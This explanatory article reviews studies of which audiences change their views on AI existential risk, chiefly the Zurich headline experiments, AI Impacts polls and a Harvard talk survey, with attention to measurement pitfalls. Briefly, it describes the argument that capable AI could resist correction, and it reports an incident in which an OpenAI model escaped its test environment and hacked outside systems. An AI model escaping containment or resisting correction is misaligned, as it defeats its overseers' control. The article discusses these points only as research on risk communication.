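# Which audiences change their minds when shown arguments about AI risk

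## What it means to change someone's mind, and how it is measured

Research on persuasion about AI risk is the study of how people's opinions respond to arguments, stories and news about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). It has grown since May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its hundreds of signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Researchers and campaign groups have since shown people articles, videos, talks and short arguments about AI risk and asked them what they think. Campaigners can't reach everybody, so much of this work is about which people change their minds.

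Arguments about AI risk make very different claims. The mildest concern near-term harms, which people already see or expect soon, such as job loss, harm to children and misinformation. Others concern misuse, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain power over everyone else. The most extreme concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The usual case for existential risk starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly everything. Nobody understands the inner workings of these systems well enough to check what goals they have, and training rewards behaviour that looks good to human judges but may not be good. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough system could resist correction without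 any malice. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), the notice for a talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the bluntest version, that the scramble for superhuman AI has put humanity on the path to extinction. Many people who worry about AI believe only some of this, and Clearer Thinking, which surveyed Americans about AI, separates 16 concerns. Researchers often ask for a single number, P(doom), the probability a person gives to an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

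### Agreement, movement, appeal and action

A headline that voters "respond to" warnings about AI could mean that they already agreed, changed their minds, liked the message or acted on it. Reports on the subject often don't distinguish between these meanings.

The baseline is what a person or group thinks before seeing the message. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A campaigner can learn from that figure how many people agree, but not whether an argument would persuade the other 14%. Baselines also vary with wording. In the same poll, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the pollsters framed it.

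The shift is the change in a person's or group's answer after the message, in percentage points or scale points. A high baseline and a large shift need not go together, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Invented group | Worried before the message | Worried after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 87% | +2 points |
| B | 45% | 57% | +12 points |
| C | 20% | 23% | +3 points |

Group A is the most worried both before and after, and moves the least. A campaigner who looked only at the "after" column would send volunteers to Group A, where hardly anyone is left to persuade. It would be just as wrong to target the least worried people because they have the most room to move, since Group C has plenty of room and stays put.

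Part of A's small shift may be a ceiling effect, which occurs when people start so near the top of a scale that they have little room to move up. Kestin and Soares found one when they surveyed the audience at Soares's Harvard talk. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did, a rise of three points out of a possible seven. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%, a shift that mostly doesn't show up in the simple agree/disagree count.

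Appeal is how compelling people find a message, and it can differ from the shift the message produces. The research group AI Impacts asked people for their P(doom), showed each person one of eleven arguments, had them rate how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and asked for P(doom) again. One "argument" was a decoy, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the decoy ranked third from the top on compellingness and third from the bottom at raising P(doom). AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and with about 45 readers per argument, the exact ranks shouldn't carry much weight. Still, people rated the decoy more compelling than most of the real arguments, so the rating is a poor guide to which argument changes minds. Appeal can also be confused with baseline. Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial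 politics of artificial intelligence* is about which AI messages voters find most compelling, but it measures how many agree with statements by well-known people.

Action is what people go on to do, such as voting, donating, signing petitions or attending events. Opinions can change without any change in action. In a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, researchers asked people to follow particular social media creators. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports that participants' policy views moved to the left while their reported voting and protest attendance did not change. Changing one attitude also need not change related ones, as Coppock and Green (2022) found in survey experiments in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, so a person whose P(doom) rises may hold the same view of regulation as before. Someone who favours regulation may also care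 more about many other issues. An issue's salience is how high it ranks among the problems people think important.

### The designs and what each can show

The effect of a message on a person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the answer the person gives after seeing the message and Y(0) is the answer the same person would have given at that moment without it. Nobody can observe both answers, which is a problem for every attempt to measure persuasion.

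A randomised experiment gets round this for groups, though not for individuals. Researchers assign people by chance to see a message or not, then subtract:

average effect = mean answer of people shown the message − mean answer of people not shown it

Because people are assigned to the two groups at random, the groups differ only by chance in age, politics, mood and the news they have seen, so researchers can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the message. Neuroscience News describes a large experiment of this kind from the University of Zurich, in which researchers showed different accounts of AI's dangers to more than 10,000 people. Some experiments also ask the question before the message, which makes the estimate more precise. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses an influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found this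 gain in precision but not the bias researchers had worried about, from people being tipped off or sticking to their first answer.

A before-and-after study asks the same people the same question before and after a message, with no comparison group. The Harvard survey used this design at an event where Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience had another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys, and their mean P(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the event lasted only about an hour, outside news can't explain the rise, which is an advantage over studies that wait weeks. But the respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about half of those present are missing from the comparison, including 40 who answered only the first survey. Kestin and Soares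 also acknowledge that respondents may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymous polling reduces but can't remove.

The answer format also creates some of the movement. The Harvard survey offered seven ranges and scored each at its midpoint, so a person who went from 59% to 61% would be recorded as moving 20 points. AI Impacts found that people moved more in both directions when they answered on a slider, presumably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People gave lower P(doom) answers from the start when the buttons included "under 1%".

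MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, is a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used it to test 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes ranging from jobs and children to existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. People tend to give everything a high mark on rating scales, and MaxDiff avoids this by making them choose. The result is a relative ranking of appeal. The study didn't measure opinion before or after, so it can't show how far any message, whether ranked first or last, changed anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues present the ranking as evidence of what would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but the data alone can't support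 that step from appeal to action.

In a dial focus group, a few participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they react to each line. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Between rounds, the firm cut warnings from technology executives from its script and added a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Engagious credits the incident with a "sizable persuasive effect". It may well be right, but it changed other parts of the script at the same time, had no comparison group and published no figures. Dial groups are useful for finding phrases that sound silly and for suggesting hypotheses that others can test.

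### Asking people whether they changed

The simplest method is to show people something and ask whether it changed their minds. Noah Wilson did this in *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot with 100 people in the United States. Each read one of four short texts: a summary of expert worries, an explanation of how AI systems can take goals too literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, or a story about people gradually losing control to AI. The survey took three minutes on average, including the reading. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks (27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more), 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. About 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that moving public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable".

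There are several reasons to think 79% is too high. Wilson's respondents could choose among three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less". Twenty of them were his friends and family. The pilot assigned texts at random, so it can compare them, and it found no reliable difference. But it had no control group that read nothing, and it didn't ask respondents how concerned they were beforehand.

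A more serious problem is that people asked how much they changed their minds often report their current opinion instead, a habit psychologists call response substitution. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a candidate for the Senate, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters meant that they supported him anyway. On this reading, some of Wilson's 79% were already worried about AI and used the question to say so.

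Graham and Coppock checked such answers against randomised experiments on ten pieces of political information, separately for Democrats and Republicans. In 12 of the 20 comparisons, the self-reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment. A later *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* does not change that count. In one case, the self-reports were wrong about which party's support would fall more. Told that a little-known Republican legislator faced an accusation of sexual harassment, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, Democrats' support hardly changed, because they had little to withdraw, while Republicans' support fell by two points on a seven-point scale.

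It is better to ask people for their current view and then ask what they think they would have answered without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes the company's test of this method after a new COVID variant appeared. When asked directly, 39% of people said they had become more concerned, but only 17% had by the imagined comparison. If the same ratio held for AI, Wilson's 79% would drop to about 34%. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, but the test gives an idea of how much the wording alone can change the result.

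Wilson's figures may also include a demand effect, which occurs when respondents change their answers to fit what they think the researcher wants. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for this effect in online studies with over 12,000 participants and argue that such experiments are robust to it. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design normally deals with the problem. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, which is small, but the results varied widely and some went the other way. These findings offer little reassurance about Wilson's figures, because he asked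 friends to read a warning and then say whether it had worked, which made the answer he hoped for obvious.

### Traits that predict and traits that moderate

A moderator is a trait, such as party or education, that changes how large a message's effect is. It is easy to mistake for a trait that merely predicts what people think. If women start ten points more worried than men and both gain four points from a video, gender predicts worry and moderates nothing. Researchers usually separate the two with an equation of this form:

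answer = a + b × message + c × trait + d × (message × trait)

Here "message" is 1 for people who saw the message and 0 for everyone else, and "trait" is 1 for people who have the trait and 0 for everyone else. The number c is the difference between people with and without the trait when neither group has seen the message. The number d is how much more, or less, the message moves people with the trait than people without it. The effect of the message on people with the trait, called the subgroup effect, is b + d. In the invented table, if the trait is membership of group A and "before" stands in for "without the message", then a is 45, b is 12, c is 40 and d is −10. Someone who reported only c would call A the receptive audience, although the message moves A by only 2 and B by 12. Estimating d precisely also takes a far larger sample than estimating b.

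The Harvard data showed the reverse of the gender example. Prior familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with people's P(doom) before the talk, but the more familiar people said they were, the less their estimates rose (a correlation of −0.38). This suggests that familiarity is a moderator, but Kestin and Soares asked about it only after the event, when the talk could have changed people's sense of how much they had known. Even a well-designed experiment randomises only the message, not people's traits. People who know the arguments may also be younger, more technical or more stubborn, and any of these could explain why their estimates moved less.

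## How far the average person moves

People who have just read a warning about AI are, on average, slightly more worried than people who haven't. A group is unusually receptive only if reading a warning raises its worry by more than this average difference.

### Beliefs about the danger

The strongest evidence comes from the Zurich research mentioned above, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Its three experiments were preregistered, meaning that Hoes and Gilardi filed their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and each sample was balanced for ideology and gender.

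Each person in the three main treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risk, another about near-term harms (which Hoes and Gilardi call immediate risks) and the third about the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. A control group read nothing.

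The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 could mean that one reader in four moved up a point and the rest didn't move, but other patterns would give the same average. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31. This was a smaller shift relative to the length of the scale, about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10, compared with about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5.

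The ten-point result is also less certain. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. They therefore adjusted their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect. After adjustment, the ten-point result had a p-value of 0.25, which is almost no evidence of an effect, while both five-point results remained significant.

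A quarter-point increase on this question does not necessarily mean a rise in P(doom), because the question asked how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome. Someone can believe that AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome is within ten years and how significant it would be. For existential outcomes, though, the article gives numerical effects only for capability. The increase may partly reflect a change in people's sense of how powerful AI is. In the first experiment, the existential headlines also raised AI's perceived capability to cause near-term harms by 0.18 points, although they were not about those harms. Because the control group saw an empty page, it is also unclear whether reading any five news items about powerful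 AI would have had some of the same effect.

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. Each article explained that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse them or because they get out of control. The fear version ended there. The hope version also highlighted promising work on reducing the risk, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. Readers then rated existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised their ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one.

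The fear article had its most striking effects at the two ends of the scale. The share of people answering 1 was a third of the control group's, and the share answering 7 was 9% instead of 2%. If the four groups were of equal size, that is about 27 people instead of 6, a gap too big to be due to chance. Still, 91% of the people who read this article, the most frightening of those tested, did not answer 7. And because the comparison is between groups, we can't tell who moved. The additional people answering 7 may otherwise have answered 6, and those who would have answered 1 may have moved only to 2.

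Roniger attributes the ranking of the articles mainly to the fear they aroused, partly offset by readers finding the fear article less believable. That is plausible, but she randomized only which article people read, not how frightened they felt, and people who are easily frightened may also rate risks highly. She acknowledges that something else about the wording could also explain the differences, because she wrote only one article for each tone. She also says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, struggled to choose a statistical method and would like others to check the results.

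The AI Impacts polls measured P(doom) directly and found less movement. In the main poll, of about 500 people, the average answer before reading anything was 24% and the median was 11%. After respondents read one short argument for AI risk, the average rose by about 1.3 points. The poll had no comparison group that read nothing, so some of that rise may have nothing to do with the arguments, as discussed below.

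### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of the existential risk argument often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi mainly set out to test the claim about distraction. If it were right, people who had just read about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and job losses.

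On the whole, the existential headlines did not lower readers' ratings of near-term harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ratings of how likely near-term harms are rose by 0.36 points in the second experiment and 0.07 in the third, and neither increase was significant after adjustment. A borderline result that did not recur in a larger sample is weak support for critics who say existential risk distracts from near-term harms. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential risk narratives do not distract people from these harms. Elsewhere in the article they say they found no consistent evidence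 of distraction, which fits the results better because the experiments can't rule out a small effect.

In the third experiment, people considered near-term harms more likely than existential ones, and more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two as about equally serious if they happened, which is surprising because existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps people treat "how significant would it be" as a question about how much they care.

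The critics also argue that warnings about extinction distract institutions, which these experiments don't test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Ministers have a fixed number of hours to divide between risks, while a survey respondent can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. But for a campaigner deciding what to tell the public, the finding is fairly reassuring, since a warning about extinction doesn't seem to reduce concern about jobs or misinformation.

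### From worry to policy

The message that worries people most may not be the best at winning their support, which is usually what campaigners want. Roniger asked her readers whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Average support was highest among those who read the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. Roniger thinks hopeful readers were more inclined to believe that regulation would work and found the article more credible, which made up for their being less afraid. Readers who were more afraid still tended to support regulation more.

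The results were different for a six-month pause on some AI development. The fear article increased support the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less supportive. This makes sense, because someone who has just read about promising safety work would see less need for a pause. If the dissertation is right, campaigns for a pause and for an agency might need different articles, but it tested only one article per tone, so this hypothesis needs more testing before a campaign relies on it.

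Roniger also asked whether people intended to look for more information about the risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months. The fear and hope articles both slightly strengthened those intentions. No one checked six months later whether the conversations took place.

Experiments on other unfamiliar dangers show the same gap between feeling a risk and wanting something done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how an event would affect their own lives. The event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to research training in one preregistered experiment (1,007 people), and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894 people). Some participants instead used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, and others read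 a professionally written story on the experiment's topic.

Compared with the irrelevant writing, the personal stories made the risk feel closer by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average, so it can be used to compare results from different scales.) Policy attitudes moved by 0.67 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.10 for science funding, which was not distinguishable from zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected more movement on satellites because the subject is less polarising. However, they also changed the attitude questions between the experiments, partly to avoid ceiling effects, and this may account for some of the difference.

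Answers on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation of about one point. If that holds in Hoes and Gilardi's study, their effect on perceived capability is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. That is respectable for five headlines, but well below the satellite result, which came from six minutes of active writing on a topic that few people had ever had reason to take sides on.

Most of the newer large experiments don't measure belief in AI risk. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos and finds that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In its example script, AI is about to take 75% of jobs and the government must guarantee everyone a new one. A viewer who moved toward the Democrats because they liked the job guarantee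 would count as persuaded, even if their view of AI hadn't changed. The preregistered experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, is about automation and the economy.

### When people also hear the other side

In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger, nobody contradicted the messages. Outside a survey, people hear objections, and AI Impacts accidentally found what effect objections can have.

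In its first poll, each argument appeared with counterarguments underneath, all taken from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, that nobody will work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. The first objection listed under it is that it's unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

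AI Impacts reports results for 40 people who saw counterarguments along with the argument. Of these, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the second and fourth polls, which had no counterarguments, P(doom) rose overall.

The poll had only forty people, but if they had been equally likely to move up or down, a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur only about once in 80 polls. So the fall was probably real. It is less clear whether the counterarguments caused it, because the comparison is between separate polls, and people weren't randomly assigned to see objections or not. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments did cause the fall, and that seems the most likely explanation.

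Yet P(doom) went up at the Harvard talk, where the audience heard objections too. One difference is that Soares could answer them. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts results suggested following every counterargument with a reply, hoping that the two would cancel out and preserve the original argument's effect. Another difference is that the Harvard audience had chosen to come to a talk on the subject and the poll respondents had not. An inexpensive experiment could test whether replies matter by randomly giving people the argument alone, the argument with an objection, or the argument with an objection and a reply.

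The effects of one-sided messages seem closer to the most that a single exposure can achieve than to what would remain after people hear a sceptic's objections, though nobody has yet run a study to test this. Real campaigns, however, reach people more than once, and the effects might add up. All of these studies measured effects soon after a single message, so they provide little evidence about lasting or cumulative change.

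### How much of the movement is noise

In the main AI Impacts poll, where nobody saw counterarguments, 20% of people (about 100) raised their P(doom), 15% (about 75) lowered it, and 65% gave the same answer. If the arguments had no effect and people changed their answers at random, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one in 14 polls. The arguments probably had some effect, but the evidence falls a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

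Fifteen percent of respondents lowered their P(doom) after reading only reasons to be worried. Some may have found the argument so weak that it reassured them. Many probably just couldn't give the same number twice. That kind of error goes in both directions, so some of the 20% who raised their estimates presumably did so by accident too. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their P(doom) from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts found many combinations of ratings, probabilities and comments hard to make sense of.

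The decoy argument about music gives another reason to doubt the numbers. It had the same introduction as the real arguments, which told people they were about to read a reason why AI might threaten humanity, and two real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising P(doom), probably by chance. If being asked twice, or being told to expect an argument about a threat, raises answers slightly, then some of the 1.3 points came from the survey itself. Subtracting the change in the decoy group's P(doom) would give a better measure of a real argument's effect.

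The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use often, came last. The claim was that experts assign a substantial probability to human extinction, with 5% given as an example. A reader offered a sensible explanation for this odd result. The people polled already had a higher number in mind, so many of them learned from the argument that experts were less worried than they were. The appeal might do better if it cited experts who give 20% or 50%, or if it were shown to people who start at 1%.

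The best-performing arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand: people's own bad aims, catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as rival agents ranked lower. The exact order means little, but this grouping is more reliable than the rank of any single argument.

The answer format also mattered. AI Impacts counted each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, so "5% to 25%" became about 11%. The Harvard survey's midpoint method would have made it 15%. People switched buttons about as often as they changed a typed number, even though such wide ranges should hide small changes.

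The wording of a survey question can affect answers more than any message does. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a recent Pew survey, 37% did so, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In the Blue Rose Research slides, 18% of respondents were optimistic when asked about AI's long-term impact on society, and 44% when asked about its future development. Because these differences are so large, a message's effect of a point or two can be detected only if everyone answers the same question in the same format.

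In Wilson's pilot, 79% of people said they had become more concerned, while in the AI Impacts poll only 20% gave a higher number after reading an argument. The two studies used different texts and surveyed different people, but much of the gap probably comes from the different questions they asked.

### The sizes side by side

Dividing each rise by the length of its scale gives a rough comparison:

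| Study and question | Compared with | Average rise | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment, capability | People who read nothing | 0.28 (1 to 5) | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment, capability | People who read nothing | 0.25 (1 to 5) | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment, capability | People who read nothing | 0.31 (1 to 10) | 3% |
| AI Impacts, P(doom) | The same people earlier | 1.3 points (0 to 100) | 1% |
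| Harvard talk, P(doom) | The same people earlier | 6.4 points (0 to 100) | 6% |

The rows measure different beliefs, and the last two lack a control group, so the table can't be used to rank the messages. It does suggest that a shift of 15% or 20% of a scale in any subgroup would be unusual, and that a claim of one would need good evidence. The main article by Hoes and Gilardi reports only averages, with no breakdown by party, education or earlier views. Smaller studies have few people in each subgroup. If Roniger's four groups were equal in size, each article would have about 300 readers, or 150 of each gender, and only a large difference between men and women could be distinguished from chance.

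The Zurich experiments also date from 2024, and the public has heard a lot about AI since. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. According to Blue Rose Research, AI rose in importance more than any other issue over the preceding year, though it still ranked 29th of 39. The same five headlines might have less effect today because more readers are already worried, or more effect because the claims sound less like science fiction.

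## Newcomers and people who already know the arguments

The best evidence that some people move much more than average comes from the Harvard talk. People who had heard only a little about existential risk raised their P(doom) by 12 points on average, while people who had heard a great deal raised it by 3. If that difference is real and holds elsewhere, campaigners should look for people who are new to the subject. But the result comes from one evening, and only 15 people were in the group that had heard a little.

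### What happened at Harvard

The event, on 11 March 2026, was about a book Soares co-wrote. His questioner, Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, had gathered objections beforehand from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing and may therefore be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand human goals and values.

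In their P(doom) question, Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore give a high answer and still have a low P(doom) overall. The seven answer ranges were under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same bin. The median answer rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. Because a median of binned answers can only jump from one bin to another, a few people crossing a boundary can be enough to produce a rise that large. The mean rose by 6.4 points, and the share of people answering 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%.

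The second survey also asked how much people had heard or read, before that day, about arguments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. The results differed a lot by familiarity:

| Heard or read before | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
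| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all, and the totals imply that this person moved up too.

The share of people who moved up falls steadily as familiarity increases, but the mean shift is nearly the same for people who had heard a little and people who had heard a moderate amount, and only then drops sharply. The two means are close because fewer of the moderately familiar moved up, but those who did went further. The averages imply that they rose by at least 27 points on average, compared with about 20 for the people who had heard a little. So it may be a mistake to look only for complete newcomers. People who had come across the arguments without studying them were nearly as receptive, and there were twice as many of them in the sample.

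The fall among experts comes from two people who each seem to have moved down about one bin, which could reflect a tiny change of mind. Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend weak, and suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with objections like the one about language models.

A ceiling effect, in which people who knew the arguments were already too worried to move much, doesn't fit the data well. Before the talk, their estimates were not noticeably higher than the newcomers', and an average of about 50% leaves plenty of room to increase. The averages alone don't rule out a ceiling, because a well-read group could include some people near 100% and others near zero. But a strong ceiling effect should also have made people who started high move less, and Kestin and Soares found that starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved. The two groups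 differed only after the event, when newcomers tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25 between familiarity and P(doom)).

### Reasons to doubt the pattern

The biggest problem is probably that people rated their familiarity only after the talk. Someone it had persuaded may have felt the arguments were new and answered "a little", while someone unmoved may have felt they had heard it all before. A few such people would be enough to create the pattern. If four of the nine people who moved up in the "a little" group had really heard a moderate amount, moving them to the correct group would make the share who moved up 45% in the first group and 46% in the second.

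People's answers about how much they have heard are also not very consistent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of mostly the same Americans, about four months apart. Answers to "how much have you heard about AI?" in the first survey correlated at only 0.56 with the same people's answers in the second. Some people will have heard more in between, but much of the inconsistency is probably noise. Pure noise would tend to make the difference between newcomers and experts look smaller than it is. Errors that depend on whether the talk persuaded people are more worrying.

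People can also know more or less than they say they do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tested Americans' knowledge of AI and asked them to rate it themselves. People with high scores were more accepting of the risks and wanted heavier regulation. People who called themselves advanced or expert tended to have views like those of the low scorers. Nobody tested the ten self-described experts at Harvard, so they could have been AI researchers or people who had read many blog posts about AI.

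Even if everyone had reported their familiarity accurately, it might not be the cause, because people who have heard a lot about AI also differ in other ways. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91% of heavy users of AI had heard at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 53% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. 29% of the heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of the non-users. If the well-read people at Harvard also used AI more, that experience may have made them harder to alarm. Kestin and Soares could check one alternative explanation, a connection to academia, and found no significant difference between the 25 people who had one and the 64 who didn't.

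Social pressure to report a higher risk could also have affected newcomers most, because they have no settled view to defend, unlike people who have argued about AI for years. Kestin and Soares think the changes were real updates, partly because people who raised their P(doom) also tended to become more confident in it (correlation 0.29). Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience. This is only weak evidence of real updates, since someone who wanted to please the speaker might well raise both answers.

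Both authors also took part in the event they evaluated, and Soares is president of an institute that wants people to accept his conclusion. This is a reason to examine their choices in the analysis, though not to distrust the counts. A couple of those choices make the results look better. They tested for a fall among the experts and a rise in the other groups, which makes sense only after seeing which way each group moved.

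The likelihood ratios need a discount as well. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For people who had heard a little, Kestin and Soares give 512 to 1. All nine who moved went up, and if each had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. The competing hypothesis is that people in this group who move always go up, which makes the result certain. But they took that hypothesis from the data, and a hypothesis chosen to fit the data as well as possible can never lose. A fairer competitor would spread its bets in advance, treating every chance of moving up from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The ratios then shrink considerably:

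| Group | Hypothesis fitted to the data | Bets spread in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole audience, moving up | 3,734 to 1 | about 590 to 1 |
| Heard a little, moving up | 512 to 1 | about 51 to 1 |
| Experts, moving down | 4 to 1 | about 1.3 to 1 |

The first two are still good evidence that people tended to move up, but the third is almost no evidence of it. Politeness would also have moved people up in the first two.

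The comparison that matters here is between newcomers and everyone else, and none of these ratios provides it. In the "a little" group, 9 of 15 people moved up, compared with 7 of 32 in the "a great deal" group. If familiarity made no difference, a gap that large would occur about one time in 50. The gap is probably not due to chance, and the main uncertainty is what caused it.

### Why exposure should matter

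There is a good reason to expect newcomers to move more, which makes the Harvard result easier to believe. In a simple model of how people update, a message pulls them part of the way from where they are to where it points:

shift = weight given to the message × (position of the message − prior position)

Suppose two people start at 50% and hear a case for 80%. A newcomer who gives the case a weight of 0.4 moves 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. A well-read person who gives it a weight of 0.1 moves 3 points. These illustrative weights were chosen to match two of the averages in the Harvard data, so the match is not evidence for the model.

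The weights differ because the newcomer and the well-read person have different amounts of other information. If an opinion is the average of all the considerations a person has come across, each counting equally, then a talk that adds two considerations to the newcomer's three has a weight of 0.4. If the well-read person already has eighteen, the same two have a weight of 0.1. The talk would probably add fewer than two for the well-read person, who has heard most of it before. Hearing the same argument again shouldn't count as a second argument, although people don't always manage to ignore repetition.

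The model also predicts that people who start further from the speaker's estimate will move more, but at Harvard starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved. With a weight of 0.4 and a speaker who says 80%, someone who starts at 20% should move up 24 points, and someone who starts at 70% only 4. Perhaps 89 people and seven wide bins are too little to detect the relationship. Or perhaps people who start low think less of a speaker who says 80% and give him less weight, which would partly cancel the effect of the extra distance.

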